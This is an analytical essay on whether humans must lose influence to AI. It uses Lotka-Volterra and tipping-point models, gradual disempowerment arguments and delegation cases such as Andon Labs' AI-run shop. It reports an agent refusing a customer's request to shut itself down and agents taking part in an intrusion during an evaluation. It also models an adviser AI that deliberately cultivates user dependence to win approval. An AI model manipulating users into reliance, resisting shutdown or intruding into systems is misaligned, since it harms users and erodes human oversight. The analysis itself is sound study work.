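# Whether Humans Must Lose Influence to AI: Models of a One-Way Interaction

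## Human influence on systems run by AI: the question and its terms

Artificial intelligence changes how people live, and people decide which AI systems to build, buy, regulate and switch off. Several writers have modelled this as an interaction between a human population and an artificial one. Some conclude that the interaction will become one-way, with AI shaping human life more and more and people shaping AI less and less, until nobody can reverse the change. Others expect law, institutions, engineering and people's continued usefulness to preserve influence in both directions. Much of the disagreement depends on what "influence" means, which the example of a small shop in San Francisco helps to illustrate.

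Andon Labs is a startup that tests AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a credit card. It signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district and told an agent named Luna to open a store there. SFist (2026) reported that Luna's only other instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. The agent chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to blooloop, a trade site for visitor attractions, and it hired staff after posting job listings and interviewing applicants by phone. It also failed to schedule anyone to work. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and taking the harder questions to "the Board". This self-description deserves some caution.

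Nobody connected with the shop has obviously lost influence over it. The owners can cancel the credit card, customers can walk past, and workers can object, as they did at a sister café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) relates that an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café's kitchen, which had no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

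Suppose a larger and more ordinary firm hands its purchasing to agents this year, its hiring next year and its planning the year after. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals while companies work out how much authority to give them. No single step takes away anyone's vote or share. But by the end, the owner is reading plans that an agent wrote, from figures that an agent collected, about staff whom an agent picked. At some step the owners, workers and customers may have lost some influence over what the firm does, but it is hard to say which step.

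How much agents can do alone in late 2026 depends largely on the job. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, doubts that people could do much better than an agent at running a vending machine. It also reports that an agent named Vendo, shopping for about 25 journalists at once, lost track of several orders and then bought everything the night before the event. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem in September, and that about 700 of the 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in an intrusion into another company's systems.

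### What counts as influence

Human influence is the degree to which what people want changes what a system does. It depends on whether the system would behave differently if the people concerned wanted something different and everything else stayed the same. The owners of Andon Market surely have influence over the shop, since Luna would presumably start ordering books if they decided they would rather have a bookshop. The neighbours have less influence, because their wishes reach the shop mainly through what they buy.

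Good results alone are not enough to pass this test. If a shop stocks exactly what its neighbours like, but would have stocked the same things whatever they liked, it serves them well even though they have no influence over it.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts for the benefit of people, and each model measures it differently. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to economies and states as well as to software. Lo and Zhao need a number for their equations, so they use the share of occasions on which an AI system gives up some of its own growth to provide a service to people. A program that pleases everybody without giving up any growth is well aligned in Kulveit's sense, but Lo and Zhao's model includes no such program.

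Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two ways people keep large systems working for them. Explicit control is influence through deliberate acts such as voting, buying, regulating, owning or switching off. Implicit alignment is the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they need people to function, whether or not anyone intends it. The Stockholm café needs baristas because, as Petersson joked at a business conference that Lichtenberg covered, there is "no API for a coffee maker", meaning no interface through which software could operate one. Whatever goals its agent has, the café must offer hours and wages that some barista will accept. A state that needs soldiers and taxpayers faces the same kind of constraint. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will weaken this constraint by removing the need for people. The two categories overlap, since a strike is a deliberate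 act that works only while the employer needs the strikers.

Formal authority is the power set out in documents, such as who owns the shares, who signs the law, and who may overrule whom. Luna has no formal authority, since Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the two shop workers, with guaranteed pay. Yet Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the agent as effectively the chief executive. The baristas who argued with Mona about the eggs had some effective influence but hardly any formal authority.

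Authority without influence is the more worrying combination. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still pass the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, and who would need still more AI to check the answers. People can keep their influence without supervising everything. The standard in Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. That seems about right, since by any stricter standard people would already have lost their influence over the electricity grid.

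It also matters whose influence is at stake. Vendo refused when one of the journalists asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a person. The refusal is less worrying because the journalists were customers trying to break the system, and one of them had already tried to deceive it with a forged letter. If any customer could switch off an agent, its owner would have very little control over it.

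The same difficulty arises at the scale of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the existing debate often concerns a small group of people who gain power through AI, and they add the possibility that power passes to the AI systems themselves. If a dozen owners directed every AI system on Earth, human wishes would still change what the systems did, so humanity as a whole would have kept its influence, but nearly every person would have lost theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency as a single quantity between 0 and 1 that varies over time, and they concede that it leaves open how influence is distributed among people. A model with one undivided human population has the same limitation.

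Sienicki and Sienicki treat biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and meaningful agency as separate features of a future, none of which guarantees another. People could lose most of their civilisation in a war but keep full control of what remained, or they could live comfortably and control nothing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild form of the second case, which they call relative disempowerment and compare to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some respects are more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In their scenario, labour's share of income falls towards zero, people live well on capital, redistribution or a basic income, and AI systems make a growing proportion of the economic decisions.

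Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that whether a comfortable life without influence would be a catastrophe is partly a question of values. There is also a practical worry that if the system stopped providing for people living this way, they would have no means of making it start again.

### Populations, lineages and feedback

Describing people and AI systems as two populations borrows an idea from ecology. Each has a size that grows or shrinks, and the growth of one may depend on the state of the other. The term "ecosystem" is broader because it also includes the surroundings each side depends on, such as farmland and clean water for people, or power stations and chip factories for machines. Forrest Landry relies on this broader concept when he argues that machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.

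AI systems are harder to count than people, because one model can run as thousands of copies and some models are far larger than others. Lo and Zhao therefore count computing power. They define an individual, which they call an AI instance, as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, so one human generation spans between 25 and 120 AI generations. An instance has "offspring" when the revenue and attention it earns pay for more instances in the next cycle.

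An AI lineage is a set of AI systems that share inherited features, such as a model family with common weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or common training methods. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it belongs to a lineage with every other copy of that model. Lineages matter because systems with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail together, and because selection acts on the features a lineage passes on. Selection is the spread of some variants over others because people or markets copy, fund or keep them more often. It doesn't require a machine that wants to reproduce, since a model can spread when customers prefer it and it gets more servers as a result.

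Biological terms can mislead, though. Unlike wild animals, AI systems have investors, and people still have considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and replicated, as Lo and Zhao point out. A population model can also assume its own conclusion. If the modeller leaves human behaviour out of the equation for AI growth, that choice alone makes the relation one-way. With any such model, it is worth checking whether the one-way result was derived from the equations or assumed in writing them.

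These models also rely on feedback, in which the effects of a change act back on the change. Balancing feedback counteracts the change, as when Luna orders too many candles and the unsold stock ties up money, leaving less for the next order. Reinforcing feedback strengthens the change. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and workers who expect AI to take over a skill and stop investing in it, so fewer people can do the work and the case for using AI grows.

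Reinforcing feedback can help people or harm them. In Lo and Zhao's model, a larger human population can do more to restore AI systems after a failure. A lineage therefore gains more from serving people, and its service helps the population grow. If the population is shrinking, the same loop speeds the decline. The model also has a balancing loop where AI systems cannot recover without human help. When the human population declines, fewer AI systems survive the next failure, so fewer remain to harm people.

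### From Butler to the 2020s

The hope that machines would be friendly to people because they depended on them is older than the computer. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter of 13 June 1863 to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to levers, watches and steam engines. Butler expected machines to succeed humankind as rulers of the Earth and to rule kindly. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make more of them.

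Butler undercuts this reassurance in the same letter. He writes that the breeding of machines will always remain in human hands, but a little later he says that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since human interest lies in that direction. He ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is already impossible, human servitude has begun.

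A farmer who depends on a horse has good reason to feed it, but the horse has no say in which field to plough or which foals to breed. Similarly, even if Butler was right about dependence, that dependence might secure human welfare but leave people with no influence.

Over a century later, Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that people would design organisms that would then evolve rapidly into something else. They thought these organisms would need people at first. The computer viruses of the time could copy themselves but evolved mainly through human programmers, a relation Farmer and Belin called symbiotic. Next, people would modify the machines' "genomes", meaning their blueprints, to the advantage of both. Eventually control of the blueprint could pass to the machines. Farmer and Belin thought economic incentives made the emergence of artificial life unavoidable,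 and they urged people to shape it while they still could. They wrote that no species lasts forever and that humanity's successors might be "glorious, enlightened creatures", and they did not regard the end of human dominance as a disaster in itself. They worried most about self-reproducing weapons that nobody could dismantle.

In the 2020s attention moved from machines that copy themselves to institutions that stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies come to prefer dealing with one another, until they have no business reason to protect human well-being. Kulveit and colleagues named the general process gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. In November 2026 Lo and Zhao returned to Butler's conjecture with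 equations, and found that dependence favours helpful AI only if people direct their help towards the systems that help them.

### The two positions

Writers who expect a one-way outcome argue mostly from competition. A firm that keeps people in every decision is slower than a rival that does not, and states face similar pressure from other states, so each hands a little more control to AI. Institutions kept serving people because they needed them, and the handovers remove that need. Votes and regulations remain, but they weaken because companies that profit from the change can spend the proceeds on lobbying and persuasion. The argument does not assume that AI is hostile. Among its supporters, Landry holds that the outcome is inevitable, while Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, though they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

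The opposing view is that a loss of influence is one possible result of bad arrangements, and that better arrangements can prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and the authority they have granted. Institutions also restrain one another, as when states regulate markets and culture influences governments. Engineers can design systems that people can correct, and as long as AI needs something that people supply, people can attach conditions to supplying it.

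Kulveit and colleagues reply that the links between institutions carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. This is a good reason not to rely on checks and balances by default, but it doesn't show that they will fail, since many governments eventually restricted tobacco. Those governments, however, consisted of people who were exposed to the same smoke as the voters. The two sides disagree about whether correction would still come if AI systems did most of the governing.

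## What "one-way" can mean: unequal effects, steady decline and permanent loss

Whether people could correct a loss of influence depends partly on what kind of loss it is. Someone who calls the relation between people and AI "one-way" may mean any of three things: that AI affects people but people do not affect AI, that human influence only ever falls, or that people cannot regain the influence they lose. None of these claims follows from the others, as a few everyday cases show, but they are easy to confuse because all three would be true in the gloomiest future.

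### Three separate claims

Suppose a pension scheme hands its members' savings to an AI agent under a contract that rules out withdrawals and instructions for three years. The agent's trades affect the members, but nothing the members do affects the trades. This is one-way coupling, in which one party's state affects the other's without any effect in return. The members lose all their influence on the day the trustees sign and regain it in full three years later, so their influence neither declines steadily nor is lost permanently.

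Steady decline can happen without one-way coupling or permanent loss. A shop owner checks all of her purchasing agent's orders in January and a slightly smaller share each month after that. Her influence keeps falling, but she still changes some orders, and she could go back to checking all of them tomorrow. The share she checks need not approach zero either. If it moves a tenth of the way toward 50% each month, it will keep falling but never drop below 50%.

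A loss can also be permanent while humans and AI still influence each other. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so it permanently loses the power to switch that model off. But its customers' wishes still affect which models it trains next. Human influence over AI as a whole could also rise afterwards, for instance if governments began to license the data centres where the copies run.

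People also use "one-way" when two sides affect each other unequally. A farmer affects a horse far more than the horse affects the farmer, but a lame horse still changes the week's ploughing. Even a small effect gives the weaker side some influence to use, which it would lack if it had no effect at all.

The claims also need different evidence. Records of firms delegating more decisions to AI each year would support steady decline. Evidence for one-way coupling would have to show that AI systems behave the same whatever people do, and evidence for permanence would have to show what stops the firms from taking back control of those decisions.

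### Two populations that compete

Ecologists have a standard pair of equations for two species that live off the same resources, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Economists and others have borrowed them. *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) mentions their use for technology substitution, and suggests that the two populations could stand for the capital of two computer companies. With people and AI as the competitors, the equations are:

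H′ = r·H·(1 − (H + a·A) / C)

A′ = s·A·(1 − (A + b·H) / D)

H and A are the sizes of the human and AI populations, in whatever units the modeller chooses, and H′ and A′ are the rates at which they change. The growth rates r and s apply when there is plenty of room, which might mean land, water or electricity. The carrying capacities C and D are the sizes at which people and AI would each level off without the other. The competition coefficient a is the amount of room that one unit of AI takes from people, and b is the amount that one unit of people takes from AI. A population stops growing when its own members and the room its competitor takes together fill its carrying capacity.

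To illustrate with invented numbers, let human capacity C be 1 and both coefficients be 0.5. If AI capacity D is also 1, the populations stop changing when H + 0.5A = 1 and A + 0.5H = 1, which gives H = A = 2/3. Both populations persist, but each is a third smaller than it would be alone.

If AI capacity rises to 3 and nothing else changes, the same arithmetic gives H = −2/3. A population can't be negative, so no balance exists with both sides present. An AI population of 3 takes up 1.5 units of human room, but there is only 1 unit. The human population therefore falls towards zero and AI settles at 3, even though each side affects the other and the coefficients are equal.

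Setting the human effect on AI, b, to zero gives one-way coupling in the strict sense, because nothing about people now appears in the equation for AI. With AI capacity back at 1, AI grows to 1 and takes half a unit of room. People settle at 0.5, which is worse for them than 2/3, but they persist indefinitely. One-way coupling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for elimination.

AI's capacity determines the outcome in these examples. With both coefficients at 0.5, the human population settles at 2/3 when AI capacity is 1, at 1/3 when it is 1.5, and at zero when it is 2. The cut-off is still 2 if b is zero, because a very small human population can grow only if a·D is less than C. That condition does not include b because a handful of people take almost no room from AI, however large the effect of each one.

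In this model, a strong human effect on AI can protect people, but only if it acts before AI has grown too large. If AI capacity stays at 3 but b rises to 4, each unit of people takes four units of room from AI. There is now a balance at H = 0.5 and A = 1, but it is unstable, so a small change can move the system away from it. When people are at 0.5, they eventually drive AI out if AI is still below 1, but AI drives them out if it is already above 1.

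A related pair of Lotka-Volterra equations, for predators and prey, produces cycles. Prey multiply, predators multiply by eating them, prey become scarce, predators starve, and the prey recover. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in a simulated world of up to a million agents, where the predators learned by trial and error which actions kept them fed. Nobody programmed the cycle itself, but the designers did program starvation and breeding, which makes the cycle less surprising. The simulation contains no people, but it shows that two-way coupling between artificial populations can produce repeated losses and recoveries instead of a steady decline.

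### Tipping points and permanent loss

In the first competition example, the damage is permanent only if people die out completely. If AI capacity rises from 1 to 3 and then returns to 1 while some people remain, the human population recovers to 2/3, so a model of permanent loss short of extinction needs an additional mechanism.

One possible meaning of "one-way" is that a system has passed a tipping point, a value beyond which it moves by itself towards a different outcome. IPBES's *tipping point*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, adds that the system does not return even if people reduce the causes. It is better to keep tipping separate from irreversibility, because people can still bring back a system that has started to tip if they act soon enough.

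The following equation is an illustration made for this text, and nobody has fitted it to data:

x′ = x(1 − x)(x − k)

Here x is human influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and x′ is the rate at which it changes. The threshold k is the amount of influence people need to avoid losing more. When x is above k, all three factors are positive and x grows towards 1. When x is below k, the last factor is negative and x shrinks towards 0. The idea is that people can use their influence to defend the courts, unions and elections that give it to them, but only if they have enough of it. Ecologists use equations of the same form for animals that hunt or find mates in groups and die out when too few are left.

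Suppose influence starts at 0.6 and the threshold at 0.4, so influence is rising. Then the threshold jumps to 0.7, perhaps because AI can now do work that used to give people bargaining power with employers. Influence starts to fall, reaching 0.43 after four units of time and 0.36 after five.

If the threshold returns to 0.4 after four units of time, influence is still just above it and recovers, slowly at first. Getting back to 0.6 takes more than seven units, although the fall took only four. If the threshold returns after five units, influence is already below it and keeps falling to zero, even though the original conditions are back. Influence recovers only if the threshold returns within about four and a half units. If the threshold had jumped to 0.9 instead of 0.7, the limit would have been about two units.

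Influence that started above 0.7 would have survived the episode without declining, so the danger in this example comes from raising the threshold when influence is already incomplete. Even with the late return, the loss is "irreversible" only in the sense that it persists after its causes have gone. Influence of 0.36 would still recover if people lowered the threshold to 0.3, or if some outside effort lifted influence above 0.4.

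Climate scientists have studied the same competition between damage and repair. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, asked how far and for how long a system can exceed a threshold and still recover. Their formula limits the height of the overshoot multiplied by the square of its duration, so an overshoot that lasts twice as long can be only a quarter as high. The formula covers slow changes in systems whose healthy state disappears beyond the threshold, which does not happen in the equation for x.

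They tested the rule on a simple model of the Indian monsoon, in which the monsoon shuts down if the land reflects more than about 53% of incoming sunlight. An overshoot of two percentage points lasting 11 units of time did no lasting harm, but one of three points lasting 13.3 units ended the monsoon. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024) found in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* that the rule allows too much time for large overshoots. Beyond a certain height, doubling the overshoot can halve the safe time, whereas under the rule it would fall by only about 30%.

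So passing a tipping point need not make the loss permanent if people respond quickly. But nobody can apply the formula to human influence, which has no agreed scale, so people would not know how long they had to respond.

Whether a loss counts as permanent also depends on the time scale. The glossary in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *AR6 SYR Annex I* defines a state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than that. By this definition, a loss lasting 80 years is irreversible for the people who live through it but reversible on a scale of centuries. The idea of "natural" recovery fits politics poorly, because people usually recover lost rights through deliberate effort. The glossary also includes the weaker notion of lock-in, in which past developments determine or constrain what a system can become. For example, a city built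 around cars is partly locked in, but it can still build a tramway.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models skill loss that can be nearly permanent. In the model, people can get stuck in full dependence on AI, and recovery is possible in principle but too slow for institutions to plan around.

Evidence of permanence is hard to get. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by some date does not prove that a loss is permanent, and that anyone who claims permanence has to explain why recovery would remain impossible. In the threshold example, influence is low and barely changing shortly after the threshold falls, whether it is about to recover or disappear. To tell which, an observer would need to know where the threshold was, and a record of past influence might not reveal it.

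### Names from ecology

Ecologists classify relations between species by the net effect on each side. Applied to people and AI, the main types look like this:

| Relation | Effect on people | Effect on AI | Is the coupling one-way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | benefit | benefit | no |
| Competition | harm | harm | no |
| Parasitism, with AI as the parasite | harm | benefit | no |
| Amensalism | harm | none | yes, from AI to people |
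| Commensalism, with people as the guests | benefit | none | yes, from AI to people |
| Commensalism, with AI as the guest | none | benefit | yes, from people to AI |

Two of these relations match the claim that AI affects people without being affected by them, and they lead to very different futures. In amensalism, one species harms another and gains nothing, as when an elephant steps on an anthill. In commensalism, one species benefits while the other is hardly affected, as when a remora, a fish that attaches itself to a shark, eats the shark's scraps. The comfortable life without influence that Kulveit and colleagues imagine would be commensalism, with people in the remora's position. They would live well as long as AI's activity kept providing for them, but they would have no control over that activity.

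Neither name fits the present, because humans clearly affect AI. Developers train models on human writing, customers pay for them, and people build the chips and power stations. The names also don't show which people gain and which lose. A translation model helps a tourist, takes work from a translator and doesn't affect a shepherd who has never heard of it, so somebody must decide how much each of them counts before assigning a single effect to "people". It is also unclear what counts as a benefit or harm to AI, since a model may have no interests that extra copies or computing power could serve.

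"Parasitism" is used more often than the other names. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) models one person, one machine and one environment. The person's prompts give the machine information about the environment, and the machine fits its answers to the person more and more closely. Later, the machine has gained information while the person has lost the ability to deal with the environment effectively. The paper describes this pattern as characteristic of a parasite.

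Whether AI is a parasite is debatable, because a machine that learns about someone's garden does not leave the person knowing less about it. The harm comes from lack of practice, and some people would accept that harm for a better garden. The term also implies something more hopeful about human influence than its users may intend. Parasites need their hosts, so if AI were a parasite, people would still have something it could not do without.

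Domestication may be the closest match to the worry that humans will lose influence to AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats it as a kind of mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. The weaker partner can thrive without any say in its breeding, like the horse in Butler's comparison. People are currently the breeders, but pessimists expect AI to take over that role.

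The same two species can shift between mutualism and parasitism as conditions change, and whichever of these labels fits people and AI this year may not fit them in ten years.

### What such models can show

We can test an inference with a model even if its numbers are invented. To refute the claims that one-way coupling must eliminate people and that mutual effects keep them safe, we need only one example in which people persist under one-way coupling and one in which they disappear under two-way coupling. Finding out which example resembles the actual world would require measuring the coefficients and capacities, and it is far from obvious how to measure the room that a data centre takes from a person.

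Population size is also a poor measure of influence. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one but have no control over farming. A data centre full of agents proving theorems has plenty of computing power but doesn't set anyone's wages or pension. A model that predicts humans will remain numerous therefore does not predict what they will control.

In the competition equations, the coefficient b represents how much people slow the growth of AI by using land and electricity that AI would otherwise use. They would slow it by the same amount if they all wanted AI to grow faster. Influence depends on what people want, which the equations don't represent, so b doesn't measure influence and can be positive even when people have none.

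The equations also leave out any deliberate human response. In the bad example, AI capacity stays at 3 while the human population shrinks to zero. If people held AI capacity at 1.5 by limiting the number of data centres, the human population would settle at 1/3 instead. The two sides disagree about whether people would do this in time and whether they would still have the power to. Leaving out the response assumes that they would not or could not. Critics of disempowerment scenarios make a similar complaint about missing balancing feedback.

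It matters whether a model derives its one-way result or assumes it. In the example with b at zero, the one-way coupling is an assumption because the modeller chose that value. In the example with AI capacity at 3 and b at 0.5, people affect AI at the start, and the effect fades because the human population shrinks. That result is derived from the equations, although it holds only for certain values of the capacities and coefficients. A modeller who makes b fall by half every year has assumed the decline. To derive it, the model would need to include a cause, such as firms saving money each time they remove a person from a decision.

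It is reasonable to assume that an interaction is one-way if there is good evidence for it. Engineers who plot a spacecraft's path past Jupiter ignore the spacecraft's pull on the planet because it is far too small to matter. Anyone who leaves people's effect out of the equation for AI should have a comparable reason. Customers, investors and regulators currently affect AI companies too much to be ignored, so the reason would have to concern the future.

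The assumptions of optimistic models can also build in their conclusions. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, represents people and AI systems as a network and proves that, under certain conditions, every starting point leads to the same stable coexistence. The strength of each link between a person and an AI system depends on an average of how well each one's supplies fit the other's needs, and the model applies that same strength in both directions. If the person had nothing that the AI needed, the average could still be as high as one half, and the AI's state would still respond to the person's. One-way coupling between them therefore cannot arise in this model.

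Because the model assumes reciprocity, which Chakraborty acknowledges is a central modelling choice, it cannot show that influence will stay mutual. The stability result also requires the forces that damp change, including governance, to outweigh the forces by which people and AI reinforce each other. That condition rules out a second stable outcome, and with it any tipping point between outcomes. Domination and lock-in do appear in the simulations when governance is too weak or too strong.

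Lo and Zhao let each population affect the other's growth, and in their model human decline follows only under stated conditions, which makes it possible to argue about the conditions. Many of the other arguments about human influence are verbal, with no equations to inspect, but the same questions apply to them:

- What does the human side of the model stand for: the number of people, their skills, their income, or their power to change what AI systems do?
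- Does anything people do affect the AI side? If not, what evidence justifies leaving it out?
- If the human effect shrinks over time, what makes it shrink?
- Can people notice the loss and respond, and does the response get weaker as the loss grows?
- If the original conditions came back, would influence recover, and how long would it take?
- Which quantity decides the outcome, and has anyone measured it?

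## Delegation: when handing decisions to AI becomes a loss of influence

If people lose influence over AI gradually, they will probably hand over most of it willingly, by letting agents order the stock, write the software or draft the budget. Delegation means handing a task or decision to AI while keeping the ability to take it back. This often increases a person's influence. Someone who prices every item herself can run one shop but would struggle to run ten. The number of tasks people delegate is therefore a poor measure of lost influence. A better measure is how much control they keep over those tasks.

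### Four conditions and three hard cases

People who delegate keep their influence to the extent that they can see what the agent does, judge whether it serves them, change its goal, and take the task back. Each ability loses much of its value without the others. Someone may be free to rewrite her purchasing agent's instructions at any time, but she has no reason to if she can't tell that the agent has been overpaying for coffee.

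Taking a task back can also be hard. A family that lets an agent plan its meals can start planning them again this evening, but a firm that dismissed its payroll staff two years ago would have to recruit new ones and pay everybody correctly in the meantime. Both are formally free to stop delegating, but the firm will put up with much worse service before it does.

Independent central banks suggest that people can keep influence over what they delegate without being able to reverse every decision, provided that they can change the arrangement before too much damage accumulates. The Bank of England's committee sets interest rates, and ministers who dislike a decision normally have to accept it. The arrangement is meant to stop governments from cutting rates before elections. But the government sets the inflation target, the committee publishes its votes and minutes, and Parliament can change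 the law that made the bank independent. Voters have given up influence over each decision but kept it over the goal and the arrangement as a whole.

A central bank's critics include economists who could do the rate-setting committee's job themselves, so they can use its minutes to judge its decisions. If an AI system set interest rates and only other AI systems could follow its reasoning, even detailed minutes would not help people judge its decisions. A legal duty of human oversight would have the same weakness if the overseers could not understand what they were approving.

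An airliner's autopilot looks much safer by these standards. The pilots can watch the instruments, enter a new destination and disconnect the system with a button. But a pilot can keep full authority over the aircraft while slowly becoming less ready to use it. Park and colleagues cite a finding that 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after prolonged autopilot use. They also estimate that pilots' skills fade more slowly than the others they examined, about 25 times more slowly than the fastest-fading ones.

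Software written mostly by agents is harder to classify. Suppose agents have written nine-tenths of a hospital's booking system. The engineers can inspect every line and undo yesterday's change in a minute. But nobody has read most of the code, and tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. If the engineers ask another agent to explain the code, their judgement depends on that agent's explanation. Replacing the agents would mean paying people to learn the system or rewrite it, which could take years.

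The hospital still has influence by the definition used here, because the software would change if the hospital wanted it to. When a manager asks the agents to stop double-booking the scanner, they stop. But the hospital no longer has a fallback if the agents don't comply.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI delegates a growing part of its own research to agents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that the company's agents produced more than three days of research output for each day of human work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI has also met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Researchers often run several agents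 at once. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

This is delegation on a large scale, but the output figure measures how much work the agents do, not who decides what the work is for. If the intern works under human direction, people still decide that. A researcher who used to run two experiments a week and now directs twenty may well have more influence over the company's research than before.

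OpenAI could measure influence more directly by planting errors in the agents' work and counting how many the researchers notice, switching the agents off for a month to see which projects continue, or recording who proposes the experiments. The kind of task also matters, because an agent that writes code gives people more to check, while an agent that watches a model's training for faults takes over some of the checking.

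Kahn also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down and wants mandatory safety rules. If such wishes led to a slowdown, that would be good evidence that people still control the pace of research. But if every company wanted to slow down and none did, that would not show that delegation was the cause, because fear of competitors could also keep them going.

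### An adviser that gains by being followed

Delegation can also grow without anyone deciding to delegate. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. The driver's goals have not changed, and the assistant has only given advice.

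Oberman represents reliance by a number, ε, which is the share of occasions on which the person does what the adviser recommends. On the other occasions the person does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes after each message:

next ε = (1 − δ)·ε + η·(1 − ε)

Here δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. A flattering message might have a high η and a plain answer an η of zero. The factor (1 − ε) means reliance grows more slowly as less independence remains. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, the next value of ε is 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27. If such messages continue, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds in this case. If the messages stop, reliance shrinks by 5% each round.

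The adviser in this model seeks approval. Each round it can give the most helpful answer, or it can send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The second choice lowers its approval by c in that round. But people who already defer to an adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so each unit of extra reliance adds α to its approval in every later round. Whether the adviser gains overall from building reliance depends on how much it values future approval.

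Oberman measures patience by a discount factor, γ, which is the weight that the adviser gives to approval in the next round compared with approval now. Building reliance pays only if γ is above

c / (α·η + c·(1 − δ))

With c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01 and no fading, the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.9 would always give the plain answer, however long the relationship lasted.

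An adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 is patient enough to benefit from building reliance, but only if the session is long enough. A reliance-building message in the first round lowers approval by 0.1 in that round, then raises it by 0.01 in each later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the discounted gains total about 0.097, so the best policy is never to send such a message. A sixteenth round raises the total to about 0.102, which makes it worth sending one in the first round.

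The change is sharp, but its immediate effect is tiny. In the 16-round session, the adviser does best by sending only one reliance-building message, which raises reliance from zero to 1%. The danger is in much longer relationships. If this relationship never ended, the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed about 47% of its advice, and then go back to plain answers. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would continue until the person followed about 90%.

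A safety check at launch would miss this because the person ignores the adviser on the first day, no single message does much harm, and reliance grows later. Oberman considers two safeguards that operate throughout the relationship: a cap on reliance and a regular reset.

The cap is a limit on ε that the conversation cannot change. To show its effect, Oberman asks what people can still guarantee for themselves if the adviser does its worst. In the simplest example, someone wants to do a hard task every round while the adviser steers them towards an easy one. They are sure of doing the hard task in a share 1 − ε of rounds, so a cap of 0.2 guarantees at least 80%. The adviser still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap, and the cap can't undo harm that has already happened. If the adviser recommends selling the family home every round and the person follows 10% of its advice, the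 chance that they still own the home after 20 rounds is only about 12%.

The reset wipes the adviser's memory and returns reliance to a starting level. If that level is zero and the reset comes every 15 rounds, the adviser in the example has no reason to build reliance. But deleting a chatbot's memory may not remove a person's habit of relying on it. Oberman allows for this with a starting level above zero, and a trusting user may then still follow most of the advice in every session. Both safeguards also have drawbacks, since a cap limits good advice as well as bad, and an adviser without a memory is less useful.

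Oberman assumes that use deepens reliance and that reliance brings approval, and derives when an approval-seeking adviser would exploit these effects. In the model, the person never notices or resists the strategy. The example with 15 and 16 rounds also assumes that reliance never fades by itself, so the model doesn't derive any permanence there. The person's approval and reliance determine what the adviser does, so the coupling isn't strictly one-way.

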